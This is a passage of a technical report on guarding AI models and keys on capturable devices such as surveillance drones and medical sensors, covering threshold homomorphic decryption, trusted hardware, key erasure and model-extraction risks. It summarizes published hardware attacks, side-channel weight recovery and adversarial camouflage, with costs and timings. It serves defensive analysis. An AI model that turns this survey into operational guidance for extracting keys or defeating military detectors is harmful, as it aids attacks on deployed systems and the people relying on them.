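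The drones can decrypt without putting the secret back together. To decrypt (37, 386), they need 37 times the secret. Each drone multiplies its own share by 37, which gives 407, 777 and 298 for drones 1, 2 and 3. Combining these with the same multipliers gives 3·407 − 3·777 + 298 = −812, which is 185 modulo 997. Subtracting 185 from 386 gives 201, which rounds to 2.

This is unsafe as described, because anyone who sees 407 can divide it by 37 to get drone 1's share. Each drone therefore adds noise before sending its number. If the three drones add 2, −1 and 3, the combined noise is 3·2 + 3·1 + 3 = 12, and the result is 189, which still rounds to 2. But the multipliers can be much larger. For drones 1, 3 and 5, the first is 15/8, which is 625 modulo 997, so a noise of 1 from drone 1 would make the answer wrong.

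Stehlé describes a workaround in which each drone applies its multiplier before adding noise, so the noise stays small. The simple version is insecure, but researchers have repaired it. This method requires the drones to know in advance which three will take part, and if one of them drops out, the others have to start again. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Asynchronous Lagrange-Based Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead*, 2026) and Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues (*Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption*, 2025) work on schemes without that requirement, which would suit an unreliable radio network better.

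### Two captures, three captures, three losses

Someone who captures two of the five drones cannot decrypt anything with their two key shares, and the other three drones can carry on. But the captured drones may still be able to request decryptions, and each request would need a partial result from only one uncaptured drone to succeed. The group now serves as the decryption oracle in place of the base, so every drone needs the defences that the base needed, including a way to learn which drones are missing.

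Anyone who captures three drones can compute the key and read everything recorded under it. If three drones are lost in any other way, such as crashing into the sea, no secrets leak, but the remaining two cannot decrypt. The base can keep a copy of the key so the records stay readable, but this helps the two drones only while they can reach the base.

Changing the threshold lowers one risk but raises the other. The last column of the table gives the chance that a drone can find enough partners, assuming it has an independent 90 percent chance of reaching each of the other four.

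| Drones needed | Captures that do not reveal the key | Losses the group can survive | Chance of finding enough partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 99.99% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 65.6% |

Jamming makes these chances worse, because it tends to cut off several drones at once.

Some systems tolerate less than the table suggests because they also guard against holders that send false data. Ballandras and colleagues describe one, already in use on blockchains, that guarantees a correct result only if fewer than a third of the holders are corrupt, which means at most one in a group of five. During the preparation phase, the system also counts a holder as corrupt if it fails to answer in time, so two drones out of contact behind a hill would exceed that limit.

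### Refreshing the shares

The drones can refresh their shares much as MPC parties do, except that they add a new random quadratic instead of a single random number. The quadratic equals zero at zero, as *x* + 3*x*² does, so adding it changes every share without changing the secret. A captor therefore cannot combine two shares taken in March with a third taken in June.

| Drone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
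| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old share | 11 | 21 | 35 | 53 | 75 |
| Added | 4 | 14 | 30 | 52 | 80 |
| New share | 15 | 35 | 65 | 105 | 155 |

The new shares of drones 1, 2 and 3 still give 3·15 − 3·35 + 65 = 5. A captor who combines the old shares of drones 1 and 2 with the new share of drone 3 gets 35 instead of 5. Several drones each contribute a quadratic, and the group adds these together so that no single drone knows the whole quadratic.

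Because the secret key stays the same, the evaluator does not need new evaluation keys. Refreshing the shares also removes a captured drone from the group, since the others don't send it an update. But an honest drone that is out of range also misses the update, and counts as lost until the others restore its share. Every drone also has to erase its old share, or the captor may find it on a drone captured later.

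### How long it takes

In *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* (2025), Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues decrypted one TFHE ciphertext in 8.5 milliseconds with four holders and 24 milliseconds with sixteen, on a simulated network with a 1-millisecond ping. With a 10-millisecond ping, decryption took about 56 milliseconds for either number of holders, mostly because the holders must exchange five rounds of messages. An earlier system that relies on added noise took 316 milliseconds. Zyskind and colleagues don't need to add noise because they use multi-party computation to remove the ciphertext's own noise before anyone sees the result.

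Fifty-six milliseconds would fit into the half second the drone has to brake, but not into the 33 milliseconds between video frames. However, each ciphertext in this test held a single bit, and the timed version needs every holder to take part, so losing one drone would stop decryption. The holders must also prepare by exchanging about 4.5 megabytes each per decryption. That takes 36 seconds over a 1-megabit-per-second radio, so the drones would have to do it before launch.

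*Ajax* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets any sufficiently large group of holders decrypt, which suits the three-of-five arrangement better. Averaged over 20,000 ciphertexts, decryption with two holders took 0.9 milliseconds per ciphertext on a local network and 5.4 milliseconds on a network with a 100-millisecond round trip. With fourteen holders, it took 5.7 and 54 milliseconds. A single urgent label would take longer on the slower network, because the messages alone take about 100 milliseconds. The security proof also assumes that the holders follow the protocol, which a captor has no reason to do.

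The holders can generate the key together, so that no machine ever has all of it. Cong, Dahl and colleagues describe a key management system from the company Zama that works this way. Hu and colleagues needed 17.6 seconds to generate a set of keys among three holders on the local network and 219 seconds on the slow one. For drones that start from a common base, it is simpler for the base to distribute the shares before launch.

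According to *PANTHERIA* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2026), the software libraries OpenFHE and Lattigo already support threshold CKKS, including arrangements in which any three of five holders can decrypt, but their protection assumes that holders follow the protocol. The PANTHERIA team plans to use Zyskind and colleagues' method to add protection against malicious holders for schemes other than CKKS. One of the team's 26 members works at Anduril Industries, an American maker of military drones.

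PANTHERIA is one of five threshold FHE projects among the 60 entries that NIST (2026) lists for its threshold cryptography call. The teams presented their plans in three rounds between January and October 2026, and NIST has not yet set a deadline for the full submissions. Brandão and Peralta write that public analysis will follow the submissions, and then a report that may recommend further steps. Ballandras and colleagues note that the process does not lead to a standard, so an operator who may use only standardized cryptography will probably have to wait years for threshold FHE.

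## How well does protected hardware guard a key on a captured device?

Protected hardware can stop a captor who has no laboratory, and it slows inference far less than homomorphic encryption does. A captor with a laboratory can probably get past most of it eventually. Researchers have extracted keys from protected chips with equipment costing less than a good camera drone, although breaking a new chip for the first time may take months.

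A device that uses protected hardware keeps the detector's weights encrypted in storage, decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and runs the detector there on unencrypted data.

### From power-on to a running detector

1. The chip has a root key, a random number that the manufacturer burned into tiny fuses or that the chip derives from its own irregularities. Software can ask an encryption circuit to use this key but cannot read it.
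2. At power-on, the processor runs a short program fixed in the silicon. This program checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and that program checks the one after it. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. If the signatures are valid, the encryption circuit uses the root key to unlock the storage key, which decrypts the weights.
4. The detector runs inside the TEE, and the hardware blocks the ordinary operating system from reading the TEE's memory. On some processors, another circuit encrypts everything that leaves the processor for the memory chips.
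5. Before sending the drone anything secret, the base can ask for proof of what it is running. The base sends a random number, and the drone signs it together with a fingerprint of its software. This is remote attestation, and the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

If a device lacks secure boot, a captor could run their own program on it and use the encryption circuit to decrypt the weights. They could also try to read the weights from the wires between the processor and its memory chips if the memory isn't encrypted.

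Attestation shows what software a device is running, but not who is holding it, so a captured drone that nobody has altered still passes the check. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness in servers, found by a team under Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can let a client verify a genuine TEE and then divert the client's connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A base should therefore also check which drone is connecting and whether anyone has reported it missing.

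### Nearly full speed, if the accelerator is inside

Most phones and many small boards have Arm processors with TrustZone, which divides them into a normal world for the operating system and a secure world for a few trusted programs. The secure world usually handles small jobs such as key management, so it has little memory and no AI accelerator (neural processing unit, or NPU). *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) reports that existing mobile devices always assign the NPU to the normal world because its driver's internal state cannot move between worlds.

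The secure world is slow without the NPU. On a small board, Llama 3.1 8B needed 30.06 seconds of computing there, without the NPU, for the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt, compared with 1.94 seconds in the normal world with the NPU. The slower time is still not much longer than the 21.6 seconds that the fastest HE system took for nearly the same model on eight workstation cards rated at 4,800 watts in total.

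In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) brought the NPU into the protected area. They left most of its driver in the normal world to schedule jobs, and put about 1,000 lines of code in the secure world to check and launch secret jobs. While a secret job runs, the hardware blocks the normal world from accessing the NPU. A full second driver would have added roughly 60,000 lines to the code the owner must trust. Switching between two full drivers also takes 32 milliseconds, almost the whole interval between video frames.

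TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to produce its first token than an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage for each request. It generated later tokens 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. With short prompts, its first token took several times as long as on a system that already had the weights in memory. Most of the delay comes from loading and decrypting the weights and clearing memory for them, so a drone that keeps one detector loaded throughout a flight would face that delay only once, at launch.

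Wu and colleagues' system protects memory in small pages instead of a few large blocks. It produced the first token ten times faster on average than a simple CPU-only design, and other programs on the board ran at 97 percent of their normal speed.

If a detector that takes 20 milliseconds slowed down by as much as TZ-LLM's first token, it would take at most 26 milliseconds. Under homomorphic encryption, it would take five minutes at the slowdown Trieu and colleagues measured for AlexNet.

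Both TrustZone systems defend against a hostile operating system but exclude physical attacks from their threat models. This is a notable gap in TZ-LLM, which is meant to keep a model secret from the phone's user. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so the decrypted weights can be read from the memory chips. Wang and colleagues expect future hardware to solve this.

The likely candidate for protected hardware is Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which runs programs in "realms", virtual machines that the operating system manages but cannot read. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) describes memory encryption and remote attestation as part of the design. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds that realms protect only computation on the CPU and do not by themselves cover a separate GPU's memory. ACAI, a research prototype, extends realms to accelerators on the device.

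CCA was still hard to test on real devices in 2025. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) used simulation to evaluate models running in realms. Wang and colleagues noted that phones did not yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines.

### A separate chip for the keys

A secure element is a small chip that stores keys and uses them internally. The drone sends it a message and gets back a signature, but the signing key never leaves the chip. A captor can make the chip sign messages while they have it, but cannot copy the key to other machines. Sen and Dasgupta recommend secure elements for identity and key storage, but note that the variety of edge hardware makes them hard to fit everywhere.

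An HE secret key is less suited to a secure element. Many of these chips communicate at around 1 megabit per second, so even a small HE ciphertext would take several seconds to reach one unless the server shrank it first. The element would also have to multiply very long polynomials with little memory. A designer would probably store the key in the element and have the element release it to the main processor at start-up. The element would then protect the key only while the drone is off, and a captor can turn it on.

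Fuses keep their contents without power, so a captor can look for the bits under a microscope. A physically unclonable function avoids storing the key. For example, five memory cells might usually start up as 1 0 1 1 0 because of tiny differences between them. To record a key bit of 1, the manufacturer repeats it five times and compares 1 1 1 1 1 with the cells. The chip stores the result, 0 1 0 0 1, in which each 1 marks a position where the two differ.

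At the next start, one cell comes up wrong and the chip reads 1 0 0 1 0. It flips the two marked positions, gets 1 1 0 1 1, and takes the majority, which is 1. The marks can be public because a key bit of 0 and cells that start as 0 1 0 0 1 would have produced the same marks.

The key therefore exists only while the chip has power. This helps if the drone arrives at the laboratory broken, but much less if it still works.

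### Attacks on encrypted memory

The best-documented recent attacks are on server TEEs. In each attack, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

Server TEEs have weaker memory encryption than some of their predecessors. Intel's earlier design for personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same memory address. Someone monitoring the memory bus can therefore tell when a value recurs, and can learn to recognize some values without breaking the cipher.

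WireTap exploited this on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted an Intel server's attestation key within 45 minutes, using second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000.

TEE.fail, by many of the same researchers, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes and also requiring control of the operating system's kernel.

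Someone who steals an attestation key from one machine can use it to sign a statement that any computer is a genuine TEE. Chuang and colleagues used this to pass off unprotected programs as protected ones. If a base sends its detector to every machine that passes attestation, a captor with one such key can get the weights by requesting them.

Battering RAM changes how memory behaves rather than only observing it. KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham built the interposer for less than 50 euros and used it against Intel and AMD servers. Intel and AMD had fixed the same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, in software. BadRAM's equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek.

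The newest attack, DDRop, blocks selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built the attack device from $159 worth of parts and say it can be installed in minutes. On Intel servers, they read a protected virtual machine's memory and gave a machine of their own a false attestation. Intel's stronger integrity setting prevents the memory read but not the false attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop, like TEE.fail, requires control of the server's software.

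### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their guarantees. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though it recommends an integrity setting on newer Xeons as extra protection against Battering RAM.

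Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same position as its reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption by updating existing processors.

This policy may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it does not protect an operator who puts such a server in a vehicle near the front, where a captor could take both the server and the drone's uploaded frames.

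The attacks do not transfer directly to a drone, because the interposers fit between a server's motherboard and its removable memory modules, while small boards usually have soldered memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues tell owners of ordinary phones and laptops not to worry about DDRop. But the servers encrypted their memory. On a TrustZone board without memory encryption, a captor who manages to tap the soldered connections can read the weights directly.

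### Attacks on start-up and stored keys

A captor can also attack the chip while it is starting up. In a fault attack, the captor briefly disturbs the processor with a power dip, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser to make it skip an instruction or misread a setting. If the processor skips the signature check, it may run the captor's software as though the manufacturer had signed it.

Raspberry Pi tested its RP2350 microcontroller against such attacks by offering a public prize. In August 2024, it promised $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries, all of which required physical access. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired, found another weakness.

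The chip has detectors for power disturbances, and its start-up code includes defences against faults. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, still describe five attacks that defeat secure boot on a locked chip. They also read the permanent memory with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument for examining and altering chips. This method gave only the combined value of two neighbouring cells, so Raspberry Pi suggested storing every bit next to its opposite.

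Changing the chip's settings blocked two of the weaknesses. Two others had no fix in January 2025, and the company expected to correct them in a later version of the chip. It also admitted overestimating the cost of laser attacks. One winner, Marius Muench, said his entry took several months and involved many dead ends.

Larger processors have had similar problems. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) defeated the secure boot of Nvidia's Tegra X2, the processor in the Jetson TX2 board, and extracted decryption keys used later in start-up. The Jetson Orin has a newer processor, so the result may not apply to it.

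Secure elements are harder to attack, but one design had a flaw that went unnoticed for 14 years, through many security evaluations. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on the Infineon chip inside YubiKey 5 login tokens. He recovered a token's signing key from its electromagnetic emissions. The equipment cost about €11,000, and the attack took a few minutes with the opened token, then up to a day of computation. Yubico replaced the faulty software in new tokens, but owners cannot update the old ones.

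| Attack | Target | What the researchers obtained | Equipment | Time | Fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers, DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Under €50 | – | No; a setting on newer Xeons helps |
| WireTap | Intel servers, DDR4 | Attestation key | Under $1,000 | 45 minutes | No |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers, DDR5 | Attestation and signing keys | Under $1,000 | 3 minutes | No |
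| DDRop | Intel and AMD servers, DDR5 | Protected memory and false attestation (Intel) | $159 in parts | Minutes to install | Partly, by a stronger setting |
| RP2350 challenge | Microcontroller | Secret in permanent memory | Varied | Months to develop | Some by settings; others need new silicon |
| EUCLEAK | Secure element in YubiKey 5 | Signing key | About €11,000 | Minutes, then up to a day | In new tokens only |

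Some defences have held. Raspberry Pi's next challenge was to find the key of a hardened version of the AES cipher by measuring the chip's power use or emissions. The software splits each sensitive value into random shares, much as MPC parties do, so that no single measurement reveals it. Nobody had won after three months, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025), or after almost six, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), which announced that the company would remove one of the defences to make the task easier. This suggests that careful software can make a cheap chip much harder to attack, but it doesn't rule out a successful method held by a state laboratory, which would not enter a contest.

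### Leaks from homomorphic encryption on the device

HE software can leak through side channels too. In *RevEAL* (2022), Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues measured a processor's power use while it encrypted a message with version 3.2 of Microsoft's SEAL library. The power use revealed most of the random noise that keeps the message secret. One measurement reduced the work of finding the message from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 21 (2⁴·⁴). Later versions of SEAL generate the noise differently.

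A leak during key generation is worse, because it exposes everything encrypted under the key. *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks* (Aydin and Aysu, 2024) identified about 98 percent of a SEAL secret key's coefficients from a single measurement on a Cortex-M4F microcontroller. At a ring degree of 32,768, that would leave more than 500 coefficients wrong. But an attacker who could tell which readings were doubtful would have to solve for only those coefficients, a far smaller problem than finding the whole key without the leak.

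How much these leaks matter depends on when an attacker can measure the device. A drone has already encrypted its own frames by the time it is captured. After that, it encrypts only what the captor shows it, so the captor learns little new from a leak during encryption. Such a leak is more useful to someone who can secretly measure a heart monitor while the patient is wearing it.

If a drone derives a new homomorphic encryption key on board each day, a captor can measure the next derivation. Generating the keys at the base before launch avoids this.

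Decryption is the most exposed operation on a captured client. It multiplies part of the ciphertext by the secret key, and the captor can choose ciphertexts and repeat the measurement thousands of times. A TEE that keeps the key out of the operating system's reach does not prevent this. The decryption software needs protection like that of Raspberry Pi's AES, which takes more computation, though HE decryption is fast enough on many processors to leave room for it. (A captor may also be able to recover the detector's weights from emissions, without finding any key.)

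### Erasing the key in time

Zeroization, the deliberate erasure of keys, can be very fast because erasing a 32-byte storage key makes gigabytes of encrypted weights unreadable. Erasing the key does not erase the decrypted weights in working memory, which can survive for seconds after the power fails, and for longer if the memory is cold. The device should therefore overwrite them while it still has power. At 10 gigabytes per second, overwriting 8 gigabytes takes 0.8 seconds.

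Something must trigger the device to erase the key. The base can send a command if the link works. A switch can detect an open case, and a mesh of fine wires around the electronics can detect drilling. Other sensors detect light inside a sealed case, or abnormal temperatures and voltages. Software can also count wrong passwords or the hours since the last contact with the base.

Tamper sensors have to work while the device is off, so they usually have their own battery. A 220 milliamp-hour coin cell can power a circuit that draws 5 microamps for about five years. Designers often keep the key in memory that needs power from the same battery, so removing the battery erases the key. The key is also lost if the battery runs flat, which is inconvenient for a sensor in a remote forest.

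If the drone comes down in soft grass, its captor can avoid triggering any sensor for a while, because the case is closed, the mesh is intact, and the temperature is normal. A timer that runs while the drone is out of radio contact would eventually erase the key, but jamming would also trigger it. If the limit is ten minutes, an adversary can disable all forty drones by jamming their radios for eleven, without capturing any.

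False alarms also erase keys. Forty drones that each fly 250 times a year make 10,000 flights in total. If one flight in a thousand triggers the sensors by mistake, the operator loses ten detectors a year, some of them in mid-air. The flight controller should therefore be able to bring the drone home without the erased keys. In an insulin pump, erasure should remove the stored recordings but leave the pump able to give doses.

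FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. The table summarizes their physical requirements.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of unprotected keys when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A tamper-detecting envelope around the module that triggers erasure, and active protection against abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature and induced faults |

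At Level 2, the operator can tell that someone has opened the module only after recovering it, so a device that may be captured needs at least Level 3. A Level 3 certificate still covers only the module, not the rest of the drone. Even if a Level 3 chip fully protects the storage key, the detector's weights may be readable in ordinary memory on the same board.

### When a delay is long enough

An operator should plan for the time it takes to repeat an attack, which can be far shorter than the time it took to invent it. Muench needed months for the RP2350, but much of that went into finding a method. De Meulemeester and colleagues are publishing DDRop's circuit designs and software. A captor can also buy the same commercial board the drone uses and practise on it before capturing a drone. If the chip has a known, unfixed weakness, it seems realistic to assume a delay of hours or days. For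 a well-designed secure element with no published attack, months may be realistic, but nobody can guarantee that.

This is long enough for a radio credential if the operator notices the loss within an hour and revokes it. The captor can still use the working drone to send messages during that hour, but a key they extract the next day won't let them join the fleet.

Replacing keys does less to protect data the captor has already recorded. If the drone's HE key changes every midnight and the captor needs a week to extract Tuesday's key, they can still read everything they recorded on Tuesday. That may not matter if the frames show only trucks that have since moved, but a week's delay does little to protect a launch site or a patient's heart trace.

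The weights are even harder to protect, because the operator cannot change the key on a copy that is already in a laboratory. The hardware therefore has to resist attack for as long as the fleet uses similar detectors.

Some devices also disappear without anyone noticing. If a ground sensor normally reports every three weeks and somebody takes it just after a report, its hardware has to protect the link key for three weeks before the operator has any reason to revoke the key.

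## What can a captor learn without finding the key?

A captor who never finds a key can still train a copy of the model from the device's outputs, then use the copy to look for inputs that fool the rest of the fleet. The captor may also be able to recover part of the original model from the chip's emissions.

### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or weights. In its simplest form, the captor feeds the device many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new network to give the same answers. Encryption does not prevent this, because a device that acts alone produces usable results for whoever holds it.

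Trieu and colleagues tried this on a small network that sorts engine recordings from FordA, a public dataset, into two classes. Their attacker had taken over a device in the field and could send recordings to the model on the edge server, which returned only the more likely class. In the larger of two tests, the attacker sent 792 queries, made up of 30 percent of the dataset's 1,320 test recordings and a slightly altered version of each. The smaller test used 396 queries.

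The original model classified about 72 percent of the recordings correctly. The copy made with the larger query budget reached 62 percent, and the one made with the smaller budget reached 57 percent. Guessing would get about half right, so neither copy was good, but the attacker had used very few queries. A drone processing ten frames per second answers 792 queries in about 80 seconds and 864,000 in a day.

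Trieu and colleagues trained the original with differential privacy, which adds noise. With the larger budget, the copy's accuracy was 9.7 percentage points below the original's at the lowest noise level and 2.4 points below at the highest. The gap narrowed because the original's accuracy fell to about 60 percent, so there was less to copy. These results suggest that the noise did not make copying harder, although Trieu and colleagues conclude that it does.

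They did not run the attack against HE or MPC, but they argue that both need separate controls on the outputs. The answers are the same as an unencrypted model's, so copying is about as easy, only slower. That seems right, because the captor trains the copy on readable answers and does not need to know how the device computed them. The slowdown could be considerable, since 792 queries take 66 hours at five minutes per frame. But if the captured device holds encrypted weights and evaluation keys, the captor can move them to faster computers and use the device only to decrypt the results.

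The noise does help to protect the training data. Someone who steals a heart monitor might try to find out whether a particular patient's record was in that data, since models often respond more confidently to records they have seen. Differential privacy limits how much one record can matter. If *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ in a single record, *M* is the training procedure and *S* is any set of possible trained models, then

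Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, adding one record makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Trieu and colleagues reached values of around 1 with moderate noise. At their lowest noise level, ε was at least in the tens of thousands, which guarantees practically nothing.

### Reading a model from the chip's emissions

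In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the designs of 18 networks running on a Google Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, from its electromagnetic emissions. On average, they correctly identified 99.91 percent of the layer settings, including each layer's type, size and activation. In one network, their only mistake was to read a layer of 965 neurons as 963. The work took about three hours per layer, or a month for the largest network, an object detector with 242 layers.

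The researchers recovered no weights, which is easy to miss in *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models* (Shipman, 2024), a university press release that describes the result as recreating a model with 99.91 percent accuracy. They also could not always tell which earlier layers fed into a later one, and assumed that an attacker would guess correctly. The design of a deployed detector may not be secret anyway, since many developers start from a published design.

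Weights are much harder to recover. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted some weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards. Three of the same researchers co-wrote *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which used simulation to test whether such attacks could recover a whole trained network.

| Study | Target | What the researchers recovered | Measurements | What they did not recover |
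| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | 99.91% of layer settings in 18 networks | About 5,500 per layer | Weights and some connections |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million | The other layers |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million | The other layers |
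| *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* | Simulated 8-layer network, no noise | A copy as accurate as the original | 5,000 | Some exact weights |
| *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* | Simulated 21-layer network, no noise | Only the earlier layers | 200,000 | A complete copy |
| *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* | Simulated trained network, realistic noise | 34% of the first layer's weights | 12 million | Nearly all of the second layer |

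The network on the Jetson boards was a version of EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5.3 million parameters. At the reported six minutes per weight, one GPU would need about 60 years to extract them all, though many GPUs could share the work. Horvath and colleagues thought full extraction was beyond their own resources but possible for a well-funded company or state.

The newer study suggests that more computers would not be enough. BarraCUDA attacked random weights and used the correct earlier values when recovering each new one. Under the same conditions, the newer study's simulation recovered 86 percent of the first layer's weights. On a trained network, without correcting earlier values, it recovered 34 percent of the first layer's weights and only five of 288 in the second layer.

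Rounding causes part of the difficulty. A chip that keeps three significant digits would calculate both 812 + 0.3 and 812 + 0.4 as 812, so the captor could not tell from the emissions which number it had added. Depth adds to the difficulty, because a network that sorts pictures into ten classes gradually discards whatever distinguishes one truck from another. Its later layers therefore process increasingly similar numbers, which leaves the captor less to compare. Even without noise, the number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers.

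These results are for 16-bit floating-point weights. Many edge devices use 8-bit integers, which may be easier to recover, but the study left that question open. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a single 32-bit weight exactly, so high precision does not protect an individual weight. Even a partial copy is useful to a captor. In the simulations, a captor who had the early layers needed less data to train the rest, and the resulting model was better for designing inputs that fooled the original.

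Nvidia acknowledged BarraCUDA's findings and recommends preventing physical access, but that doesn't help once a drone is lost. Encrypting the weights under HE would help, because the evaluator computes on them without decrypting them, whereas a TEE decrypts them to run the model.

### Why one captured model endangers the others

Suppose a simple detector measures two features of a picture, multiplies them by the weights 3 and 1, and reports a truck if the total is at least 5. A truck with features (2, 1) scores 7. A captor who knows the weights can see that the first feature matters most, so they paint the truck to lower that feature from 2 to 1. The score falls to 4, so the detector misses the truck.

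Another detector, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, might have weights of 2.8 and 1.3. The paint lowers its score from 6.9 to 4.1, so it misses the truck too. A detector with weights of 1 and 5 relies mainly on the second feature, so its score falls only from 7 to 6 and it still reports the truck.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues measured this effect on Magika, a network that Gmail used to identify the types of attached files and send them to the right malware scanner. Gmail ran the same weights as the public version, so the researchers could design their changes to files on an identical model. These changes fooled Magika about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers designed changes on one retrained copy and tested them on another, altering ten bytes worked 35 percent of the time.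 Changes designed to fool several copies at once worked more often, and as the researchers added copies, the success rate approached that of changes designed on the target model itself.

An attack designed for one model can be much less effective against models with different designs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested networks that detect changes between satellite images. Attacks succeeded 88 percent of the time on the network they were designed for, but only 4.4 percent on average on the others. They often transferred better between networks that shared an encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared backbone (the main body of the network) affected transfer more for one type of attack, while shared pretraining and training data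 affected it more for another.

This means identical detectors are the worst choice for the fleet of forty drones. But the exact percentages probably do not apply to camouflage, because these experiments changed digital files directly, while paint has to work from different distances and angles, and in different light.

### What messages reveal without decryption

Encryption hides a message's contents but not when the device sent it, where it went or how large it was. Belfort says its encrypted chatbot cannot hide any of the three from the server. A request to Bel-0 adds about 0.5 megabytes of traffic, and streaming a 100-token answer brings the total to about 1.4 megabytes. Each token therefore adds roughly 9 kilobytes, so an eavesdropper can estimate the length of the answer from the traffic.

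A captor can observe more messages in MPC. Trieu and colleagues warn that the timing, size and number of these messages can vary with the private input if the software takes different steps for different data.

If a drone transmits only when it sees a truck, every transmission reveals a sighting. It can hide sightings by sending messages of the same size at regular intervals, whether or not it has seen anything. A one-kilobyte report every second would use less than 1 percent of a 1-megabit-per-second link. If each report is a 0.98-megabyte HE ciphertext, the drone can send only one every 8 seconds over that link. The extra transmissions also use power and make the drone easier to locate by radio.

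A captor can learn more than an eavesdropper. The device may store the addresses of the machines it contacts and the times of contact. If the device is an HE evaluator, it also contains the program that determines which operations to perform, so the captor can read the model's design even when the weights are encrypted.

### A valid ciphertext can contain a false answer

HE does not prove that the evaluator did the right calculation. Suppose a captured drone normally runs an encrypted detector and sends the result to the base. The captor can use the public key to encrypt "no trucks" and send that instead. The base will decrypt it without noticing anything wrong, and link authentication won't help if the captor uses the drone's own radio.

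The same gap exists in cloud services. Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0's server could run a different model and return its answer as a valid ciphertext. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* points out that, without a check on the server's computation, a dishonest server can also use altered ciphertexts to recover the key.

With verifiable HE, the base can demand a proof of the calculation before it decrypts. According to *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it is still a challenge to make checking the result faster than doing the calculation locally. Some recent general-purpose designs take between two and nine hours to produce the proof for a calculation of about a million gates.

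Proofs for particular operations are faster. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* reports that, for large enough matrices, a client can check the result in less time than it would take to multiply the unencrypted matrices. At the smallest such size, the evaluator produces the proof in seconds. The proofs are 183 to 250 kilobytes, so sending one at 1 megabit per second would take 1.5 to 2 seconds, longer than the half second the drone had to brake for the branch. A neural network also has to compute activations, which are not matrix multiplications.

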